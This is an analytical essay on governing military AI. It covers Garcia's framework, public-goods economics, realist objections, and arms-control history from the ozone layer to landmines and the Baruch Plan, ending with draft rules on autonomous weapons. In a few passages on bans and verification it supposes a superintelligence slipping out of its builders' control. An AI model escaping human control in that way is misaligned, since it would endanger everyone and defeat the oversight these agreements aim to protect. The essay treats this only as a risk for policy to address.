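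Garcia developed her alternative in *The AI Military Race* (2023), which rests on three concepts. The first, common good governance, is the joint creation of global public goods. The second, "transnational networked cooperation", is her account of who does the work and how. Allison Pytlak, an arms control specialist, lists its five requirements in Global Policy's *Book Review*. It requires authoritative knowledge of the problem, such as the measurements that revealed damage to the ozone layer, and precautionary rules, which let governments act before they are certain of the harm. It also requires epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who advise governments, and transnational advocacy networks, which are made up of campaigners who work across borders. Finally, the participants must cooperate to create a sense of urgency.

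Military AI meets some of these requirements better than others. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a well-established advocacy network, and many AI researchers have spoken out. Authoritative knowledge is the hardest to obtain. Scientists could measure the ozone layer from the ground without chemical companies' cooperation, but armed forces keep their AI test results secret, and experts disagree about whether the technology favours attack or defence. Precautionary rules are meant for this kind of uncertainty, but a government that fears its rival can also cite precaution as a reason to arm.

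The third concept, "humanity's security", extends concern beyond the survival of one state, which is a defence ministry's focus, to humanity as a whole, including future generations. Garcia also includes human dignity, which she believes a machine violates when it decides whom to kill. By her standard, a weapon that protected Americans but raised the risk of accidental war everywhere else could do more harm than good. Governments answer to their own citizens, however, and few would give foreigners' safety the same weight. Her proposals therefore have the best chance where national security and humanity's security require the same thing, as they do on accidental nuclear war.

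The framework itself has three pillars, which Garcia (2023), in *A global framework to govern military AI*, sets out in the book's last chapter:

- **A norm on the peaceful uses of AI.** It includes a human-centred approach that takes account of future generations, the treatment of AI as a global common, and a new treaty on autonomous weapons.
- **Risk assessment and precaution.** Governments would assess whether military AI is making the world strategically unstable, and act early out of common concern for humanity.
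- **Lessons from earlier cooperation.** These come from agreements on the oceans, the ozone layer, the polar regions, outer space and nuclear tests, and from past limits on methods of warfare.

The proposed treaty is the only part a government could sign. The rest describes how states should think about the problem, and the third pillar is mostly evidence that cooperation is possible.

### Beyond autonomous weapons

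Pytlak praises Garcia's book for combining ethics, law, technology and diplomacy, explaining opposing views, and describing negotiations that Garcia attended. But she finds it repetitive in places, and warns that its focus on autonomous weapons may be limiting for readers who want a wider view of AI in armed forces. Pytlak once sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so this last criticism comes from someone who broadly shares Garcia's aims.

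The criticism is serious because the AI that armies used in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran mostly recommended targets to people. Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War* argues that armed forces use AI mainly to augment human judgement, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*. If he is right, even a completely successful treaty on autonomous weapons could leave most military AI unchanged.

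Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, widens her earlier argument. She concentrates on decision-support systems and considers AI in nuclear command the gravest danger. She argues that states hide their AI capabilities so well that others cannot judge their intentions, and so assume the worst. She now proposes measures to build confidence between armed forces, more transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes people outside government. These measures better address the ways wars can start by accident, but governments would find them harder to write into a treaty than a ban on one kind of weapon.

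She also calls AI governance a primarily political problem. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, similarly argue that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or quality of weapons, and that many people in nuclear debates behave as if the opposite were true. If the same holds for AI, even a well-drafted agreement on software could fail because of a dispute over Taiwan.

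### Is restraint a global public good?

Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense than everyday speech does. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, classify goods by whether one user's consumption leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others from using them. With examples from AI and elsewhere, the classes are:

| | Others can be kept out | Others cannot be kept out |
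|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an AI chip | Common good: fish in the open ocean |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a secret targeting program | Public good: a low risk of world war |

Garcia's last chapter views military AI as a global public good and proposes treating AI as a global common. Neither label fits by these definitions. A targeting program does not wear out when a second army uses it, but its owner works hard to keep other armies from using it. The safety that comes from restraint can be a global public good. If the United States and China avoid an accidental nuclear war, people in Peru benefit as much as anyone, and nobody can exclude them.

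Public goods tend to be scarce because people receive them whether or not they pay. Blomquist and colleagues note that an AI company bears the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so it does too little. Governments overcome this problem at home by taxing people and making laws. No authority can do the same to governments, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). An international arrangement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each state must find it worthwhile to join and follow the rules.

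How hard it is to provide a common good depends on whose effort counts. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes goods that one state can supply, goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, and goods that depend on the state that does least. A review by Anomaly (2009) gives the example of a missile to divert an asteroid, which only one state needs to provide. A country that can build it will do so if its own benefit exceeds the cost, even if no other country pays.

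Research into keeping AI under control works much the same way. Suppose a reliable method would cost $10 billion to develop. If it were worth $15 billion to the United States, the country would gain by paying for it alone. If it were worth $8 billion to the United States and $6 billion to China, neither would pay alone, but both would gain by sharing the cost. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a government might develop such a method and keep it to itself.

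Combined effort matters for dangers that grow gradually, such as climate change. The risk of accidents with ordinary military AI is probably one of these. If half the world's armies test their targeting software properly, there will be fewer accidents than if none do, so an agreement does some good even if some states refuse to join.

Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the virus can spread again from a single place. A ban on a dangerous capability has the same weakness when one violation is enough to cause the harm. Even if every other state complies, one state could still build a superintelligence and lose control of it, or build AI that could disarm a nuclear force. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers agreements on what states ought not to do in a separate chapter, under "mutual restraint". Bans differ from eradication in that a state chooses to break a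 ban, whereas a poor country may want to vaccinate everyone and be unable to.

### When one violator is enough

A ban of this kind only has to include the states that could break it. Very few could build the most advanced AI today, and Barrett expects cooperation to be easier among a small number. As the cost of a given capability falls, more governments and companies will be able to develop it, and the ban will become harder to keep. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach early.

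The number of states matters because each one has to judge whether all the others will comply. Suppose that by complying, a state gives up an advantage worth 0.2 and gains a benefit of 1, but only if everyone else complies too. It should comply if it thinks the chance of that is above 20 per cent. With one rival, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure that the rival will comply. With nine rivals who decide independently, it needs to be about 84 per cent sure of each one, since 0.84 to the ninth power is about 0.2.

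Rich countries can often strengthen the weakest link in disease control by paying for vaccines and clinics. In AI, the weakest link may well be a powerful state such as the United States or China, and money would do much less to hold either to a ban. It could also be a frightened government in second place, since Roussel and colleagues found that the laggard can have more reason to race than the leader.

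Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits weakest-link goods, because these goods need every state to take part and states are free to stay out of treaties. The other members must then be able to penalize states that stay out. He says that a threat of punishment works only if it is severe enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules and credible, meaning that those who make it would be better off carrying it out. The obvious threat is to resume racing if the other side does. This threat is credible in a stag hunt, where the best response to a rival that races is to race too. But if leaders believe that a second racer would greatly increase the danger to everyone, they would be foolish to carry it out, and a state that cheats might count on their holding back. A threat to cut off trade or advanced chips would not add to the danger.

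Anomaly also warns against applying the term "global public good" too broadly. He accepts it for the ozone layer and disease eradication because everyone can recognise their benefit, whatever their moral views. He objects when Barrett applies it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, which many people would not want. He distinguishes outcomes that are "collectively desired" from those that are desirable according to some moral theory.

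By this standard, avoiding accidental nuclear war and avoiding loss of control are clearly global public goods. A complete ban on autonomous weapons is a doubtful case. A country with few soldiers and a large hostile neighbour may want such weapons, and would not see a ban as a benefit it shares with everyone else. Garcia may still be right that machines should never decide to kill, but her argument for this is moral and legal, and the economics of public goods adds little to it.

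### The problem of relative gains

Many realists expect a restraint agreement between the United States and China to fail even if it would benefit both, because states care how much their rivals gain. A partner that gains more may later become an enemy and use that advantage against them. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this concern central to his criticism of scholars who thought institutions could get states to cooperate under anarchy. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, Grieco writes that a state will refuse an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if it expects its partners to gain more.

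The stag hunt in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper illustrates how concern for relative gains can undermine mutual restraint. Each state gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If each state subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 5 − 5r, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets 0. If its rival holds back, a state then prefers to do the same only if r is below 0.4. At r = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for racing alone, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 0.5 for a mutual race and −1.5 for holding back alone. At r = 1, only the difference between the two states' payoffs matters, so mutual restraint is worth no more than a mutual race.

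Concern for relative gains can therefore destroy an agreement between two states, but only if it is strong. Snidal (1991) reached a similar general conclusion in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*. He found that relative gains are a real obstacle between two rivals, but matter much less when the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

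Suppose state A gains 2 from a deal and state B gains 3. If they are the only two states, A falls behind by 1 and may refuse. If there are eight other states outside the deal, A still falls behind B by 1 but moves 2 ahead of each of the others, so it has good reason to accept. Military AI is closer to the first case because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else. Snidal acknowledges that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate.

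The size of r also varies. Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer's theory treats national survival as an absolute goal and ignores scarcity. Real governments have limited means and give up some military strength for schools and pensions, which they would not do if any loss of relative power were intolerable. The objection's force also depends on the type of danger. It is weakest against limits on superintelligence, because if an uncontrolled AI destroyed both countries, neither would have gained on the other. It is much stronger against limits on drones or targeting software, where one army could easily lose more than the other.

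Negotiators can also design a deal to make the gains more equal. A freeze on the most advanced AI would preserve the American lead, which Beijing would resent, but it would also stop the lead from growing. Limits on submarine tracking would favour China, which has the smaller nuclear force, so Washington might ask for something in return. Barrett thinks differences between countries can make public goods easier to supply, because some countries can compensate others.

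### Weak institutions and cheating

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer argues that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Great powers create rules that suit them and ignore rules that no longer do. If he is right, an international AI agency would work only while the United States and China already wanted what it required.

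Keohane and Martin (1995) replied to Mearsheimer that institutions sometimes matter, and that scholars should find out when. They asked why major states spend so much on institutions that supposedly make no difference. Mearsheimer answered that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer the rival theory. But ideology is a weak explanation for spending that has lasted for decades under governments of both parties. John Ruggie added that American leaders had institutional aims when they backed the United Nations, NATO and European unification after the Second World War, and that realists who distrusted institutions consistently opposed them.

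Realists and institutionalists are closer than their exchange suggests. Logan, in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, points out that institutionalists start from realist premises about power and anarchy and, in his view, end with realist conclusions. Few institutionalists claim that an agency could coerce a great power. They think it can provide information and make it easier for states to reciprocate good and bad behaviour. This would be enough in a stag hunt, where rivals mainly need reassurance, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

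Charles Glaser, a realist, calls cooperation a form of self-help. He argues that a state that must provide for its own safety should sign an arms control treaty when an arms race would leave it worse off. The state would not be signing out of goodwill, and he would advise it to leave if racing became the better option.

Realists also expect states to cheat. An agreement can still hold if the parties deal with each other year after year, because a state that cheats loses future benefits. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 3 a year while both sides keep an agreement, 4 while it cheats undetected, and 2 once the other side finds out and races too. If discovery takes one year, a state does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes three years, it must value next year's payoff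 at least 79 per cent as much. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more patient governments have to be, and leaders who face elections or a crisis are often impatient.

This calculation assumes that the cheated state can still respond. If a secret project could produce a decisive advantage, the victim might discover the cheating too late to punish it, and patience would not make the agreement safe. The objection is therefore strongest for the capability that governments would most want to ban. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage is possible has more reason to demand early detection and to refuse an agreement without it. Someone who accepts Fearon's view that no AI could disarm a nuclear power can worry less, because a cheated state would still have its nuclear-armed submarines.

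Many nuclear agreements date from periods of intense distrust, according to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. Distrust still made them harder to reach and keep. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about how to check compliance among the difficulties in those talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

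### Whose common good?

Governments seldom admit that a rule favours them. China, which is in second place in AI, benefits from its own call for countries not to seek absolute advantage, while a freeze at current levels would benefit the leading country. A sceptic can therefore ask whether "the common good" is ever more than what the countries strong enough to write the rules prefer.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the sceptic's best example. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five states that already had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have them. Responsible Statecraft (2020) cites this bargain in criticising the Trump administration for urging countries to leave a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

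Yet most states have chosen to forgo nuclear weapons under this unequal treaty, even though, as the Belfer Center's *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control* notes, doing so is a sacrifice when future threats are unpredictable. Scholars' explanations include national security, outside pressure, norms and the benefits of membership. A state without nuclear weapons is often safer if its neighbours have none either. An unequal rule can therefore benefit weak states as well as strong ones, but it will lose support if the strong never do their part.

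Barrett writes that "There is no collective preference" among the world's peoples, so a world government would inevitably favour some groups over others. This is a good reason not to give any single body the power to define the common good. But governments that disagree about almost everything else can still agree on the few outcomes they would all hate.

Most governments are neither competing over AI nor writing the rules for it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations study of the most prominent efforts to govern AI, which found that all seven G7 countries belonged to every one, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses", since some 750 million people still lack a stable electricity supply. Chesterman thinks the most important divide may be between governments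 and technology companies, which now produce nearly all the leading models. Garcia also thinks most developing countries lack the resources to compete and the power to shape fair rules. She hopes that coalitions of small states and middle powers such as the Netherlands and South Korea will take the lead.

States outside the rivalry do not all want the same kind of arms control. India, for example, has nuclear weapons but never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military research centre, writes that great-power competition and new technology are breaking up the old treaties, and that selective restraint and informal ways of reducing risk are replacing them. A government that shares this view may prefer a hotline or a quiet understanding between rivals to the universal treaty that Garcia wants.

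Poorer countries could also lose from rules meant to control dangerous AI. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could hold back efforts to reduce poverty, and that American limits on the transfer of AI technology could divide the world into haves and have-nots. If Washington and Beijing agreed to ban military superintelligence and the ban came with tight controls on advanced chips, a hospital in Nairobi could find it harder to use AI.

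## What earlier agreements show

Governments have limited weapons and dangerous substances many times. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Garcia is encouraged by this history and by environmental treaties. According to Global Policy, she finds that the successes share several features, including ways to reduce distrust, early precautions and a role for scientists. A realist would look at what each government gave up, how it could tell whether others were cheating, and what it did once it became frightened.

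### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments later agreed to stop using them altogether. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

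Giving up CFCs was cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Other countries had less reason to act alone, so the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. They also gave poor countries ten extra years and, from 1990, money to make the change. The trade ban was a credible threat by Barrett's test, since members with substitutes to sell lost little by enforcing it.

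Scientists could also detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although governments declared almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell.

The factories in China that broke the Montreal Protocol's rules made money from cheap insulating foam but gave China no military advantage, so other governments could take years to trace them without endangering their own security. By contrast, a state that cheats on a weapons treaty may be able to use the weapon before anyone finds out. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that states can supply a global public good, but much weaker evidence that rivals can disarm.

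### Antarctica

In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes. They ruled out military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and gave one another's observers the right to visit any station at any time. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964. The agreement has held for more than 60 years.

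Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty froze these claims without settling them, so no country had to give one up. Neither superpower had much use for military bases there, but each wanted to keep the other from building them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find that bans on taking weapons to new places, such as Antarctica or the Moon, have succeeded only where the rule was clear and the weapons would have had little military value there.

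The inspections also posed little risk, because an American who walked round a Soviet research station in Antarctica learned nothing that would help to attack the Soviet Union. Until the late 1980s, Moscow refused comparable access to its own territory, where inspectors might have learned a good deal.

### The secret Soviet germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Germs were hard to control in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Three years later it joined Britain and the Soviet Union in opening the Biological Weapons Convention for signature, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The negotiators did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

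The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding part of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

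Ken Alibek, another of its leading scientists, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had in fact stopped, but without inspections it could not convince them.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that in arms control Washington usually keeps to "the substance and 'spirit' of an agreement" long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet germ programme fits that description, but it did the United States little military harm because the Americans had already decided that they did not need such weapons. The same deception over a weapon that could win a war would have been far more dangerous.

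In the 1990s diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American defence laboratories and companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could blind soldiers permanently. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army was close to fielding another. In 1995 the parties to the CCW, the treaty whose members now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet adopted the weapons as standard equipment, and the United States cancelled its own. The ban has held well, although it has no inspectors.

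Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success of the ban on blinding lasers to how little armies gave up. Armies can still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind temporarily, to much the same effect in battle. The drafters also defined the forbidden weapon by its purpose instead of by technical details that engineers could change. Moral revulsion helped, though Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed.

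Like this treaty, one on autonomous weapons could be adopted early and in the same forum. But armies would find such weapons harder to replace, because a drone that chooses its own target may be the only kind that still works under jamming.

### Landmines

Talks on landmines within the CCW produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users would not. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to bypass that forum and sign a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997, and 122 countries did so. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totalled more than 55 million mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, though for years the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using mines.

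Then five members left the landmine treaty, the first ever to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which was not bound by the treaty, and had seen how Russia wages war, according to *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) by the Russian news outlet RBC. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Ukraine, which is still a member, has declared the treaty suspended, although the treaty does not allow this, and is using mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones.

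The ban has still done a lot of good. Judging by figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), half of the 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. Most of its 162 members do not expect an invasion. The five countries that left are all close to a great power that never accepted the ban and has invaded a neighbour.

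The Ottawa Treaty is the best example of what Garcia's coalitions of small and middle powers can achieve without the great powers. It also shows that such coalitions can lose members, because the states that left were small and middle powers too. Finland, one of those states, is pressing for global control of AI while preparing to spend €100 million on mines. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) questions this combination. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would again bind Finland to limits that Russia had not accepted.

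### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give it up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors could not police nuclear industries run by individual countries, because the same mines and plants supply both power stations and bombs. The committee proposed that an international authority own or run all of them. Any country that mined uranium for itself would then be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to guess what it meant to do with the metal.

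Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June and added a condition that no state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and then discuss controls. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

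The order mattered because whichever side acted first would have been at risk until the other followed. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had to trust a closed country not to build any. If the Soviet government had accepted controls first, it would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and stopped its research while its rival still had the bomb. Even after scrapping their weapons, the Americans would have known how to make more, while Soviet scientists would not.

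Historians doubt that either government was eager for an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb after Hiroshima, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in the weeks after Baruch's speech. The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for common control of a technology that could decide a war, and it failed while only one country had that technology. Its failure suggests that agreement may be difficult even when few states are involved.

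### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman show mathematically that if inspection carried no risk of its own, two rational rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, because cheating would be caught at once and honest states would save the cost of arming.

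Someone who inspects a base for forbidden missiles also sees its defences, and may help to plan an attack on it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains 4 by cheating unnoticed and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. It stays honest if the chance of being caught is at least 40 per cent. Suppose also that its rival would lose 3 by attacking, but that what the inspectors learn is worth up to 5 to an attacker, in proportion to the chance that they catch cheating. The rival will be tempted to attack if that chance is above 60 per cent, so a deal is possible between 40 and 60 per cent. If successful cheating were worth 14 instead of 4, the chance of being caught would have to be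 at least 70 per cent, and no level of inspection would suit both sides. The same would happen if cheating were still worth 4 but the inspectors' knowledge were worth up to 10, because the upper limit would fall to 30 per cent.

States can avoid the problem if they can monitor each other without inspections. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and was hard for spies to miss. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have been able to tell the difference, but Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would then stop believing the British promise to help defend it. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964,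 but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.

Inspections can also be made less revealing. The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles covered weapons on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The negotiators settled on narrower rules, under which a sensor at one Soviet missile plant would show whether a missile leaving was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

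One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear inspections. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

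The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but fear of inspectors may not have caused all of the spending. Stalin, for example, would probably have wanted a bomb even if inspections had been harmless. Still, Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the same governments accepted limits on some weapons and refused them on others, which general distrust cannot explain.

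The model also assumes that a state has time to respond after another cheats, but a sudden breakthrough in AI might not allow that. Inspectors would then have to be close to perfect at detecting cheating.

Vaynman's more recent book finds that rivals do not sign agreements when they are sure the other side would cheat. When politics in the rival country become unsettled, they are less sure, and a deal with strict inspections becomes worth trying. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, followed Gorbachev's rise and a scandal that weakened Reagan. By this reasoning, a change of leader in Washington or Beijing could open the way to an agreement on AI, even if the new leader seemed no friendlier than the last.

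### What makes limits on weapons last

Scharre and Lamberth looked at attempts at arms control from the ancient world onwards and conclude that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States want one when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value, and military value usually counts for more. The nuclear powers have kept their bombs, for example, even though nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, which states have mostly given up.

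For a limit on weapons to work, states need a clear rule that they are able to follow, a way to check whether others are following it, and the agreement of every state whose participation matters. Limits are more likely to work when fewer states have to agree. Whether the limit is a binding treaty seems to make little difference. Fear of retaliation matters more. During the Second World War, Germany murdered civilians with gas but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas.

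Complete bans have lasted better than rules about how to use a weapon. Before the Second World War, states agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, so in wartime captains stopped doing it. A rule that a person must approve every strike could fail in the same way once jamming cuts drones off from their operators.

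Rules for a new technology are also hard to draft, because nobody knows how it will develop. In 1899 governments banned shells and other projectiles filled with poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead.

States can also want arms limits for selfish reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as separate aims, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. A deal between the United States and China on AI might have the same purpose. It could make the world safer but still fall far short of the inclusive governance Garcia wants.

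### Where military AI fits

Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to the industrial technology of the late 19th century. A promise to keep all of that technology out of war would have been hopeless, but states did limit some uses. The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's conditions to four possible limits on AI. Its judgements are rough, and some could change as the technology does.

| Possible limit | Military value given up | Could rivals see a violation? | Who must agree? |
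|---|---|---|---|
| People alone decide to use nuclear weapons | Little | Hardly | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Uncrewed ships keep their distance from other navies | Little | Yes, at sea | A few large navies |
| No autonomous weapons | A great deal where radio links fail | Rarely, since software is hidden | Dozens of states |
| No superintelligence | Possibly a decisive advantage | Partly, while it needs huge data centres | Very few states at present |

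A rule that keeps nuclear decisions in human hands most resembles the ban on blinding lasers. Leaders would give up little by accepting it, because few of them want a machine to take that decision from them, so it might hold even though nobody can check compliance. Rules for uncrewed ships resemble the old limits on battleships because other navies would notice a breach.

Autonomous weapons have a lot in common with landmines and submarines. They are useful, many countries can make them, and the states most afraid of invasion would be the first to want them back after a ban. Targeting software is even harder to limit. Like interwar aircraft, it grows out of civilian industry, and an inspector who studied it closely enough to be sure of its purpose would learn how to defeat it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that civilian uses obstruct arms control mainly by making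 it harder for states to get the information they need. A state could also reinstall forbidden software soon after the inspectors left.

A ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulties as the 1946 Baruch Plan. The leading country would want controls in place before it gave up its lead, and its rival would suspect that the controls were meant to preserve that lead. The later nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that weak systems for checking nuclear agreements failed seriously, but that the strongest system for each of three kinds of treaty has had no known major failures. Governments took decades to build those systems, and did so partly in response to failures such as Iraq's nuclear programme, which went undetected before 1991.

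Agreement on superintelligence could be easier in one respect than agreement on the atomic bomb. Stalin could expect a Soviet bomb to make his country safer, and he was probably right. A leader who feared losing control of a superintelligence would have a reason to accept limits, one that Stalin lacked.

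## What rules would have to contain and how they could be checked

States have no common way of assessing the risks of military AI, according to Garcia, and they face no penalty for breaking the voluntary principles they have endorsed. A working agreement would have to fill both gaps. It would also have to define what it limits, set a rule on human control, ban letting AI launch nuclear weapons, set testing standards, create a channel for reporting incidents, provide ways to check compliance, and give weaker states a reason to join. Negotiators have spent most of their time on definitions and human control, and almost all of their discussions have concerned autonomous weapons.

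### What the rules would limit

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons. A weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started and it could learn to do more than its makers expected. Armies have little use for such a weapon, so banning it would change almost nothing.

Most campaigners would count any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated as an autonomous weapon. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A weapon can meet this definition without using AI, as the Harpy does. Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems fall outside it, because a person still gives the order. Targeting software would need its own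 rule, and Garcia lists how humanitarian law applies to it among the questions that the Geneva talks have not resolved.

The leading proposal is a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) reported that support for it was growing, though some states thought existing humanitarian law was enough. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of new rules reply that a commander can't judge the harm an attack will do without knowing where the weapon will strike.

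The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, has proposed detailed rules (ICRC, 2026). They would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only in places without civilians or civilian property, and within limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off.

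Under these rules, a Harpy could search for and attack military radars in empty desert for a set time if its operators could call it off, but not in a city, where a radar may stand beside a block of flats. A drone that targets anyone in uniform would be illegal everywhere. One that recognises only tanks would probably be legal within the same limits because its target is the vehicle, even though the attack would kill the tank's crew.

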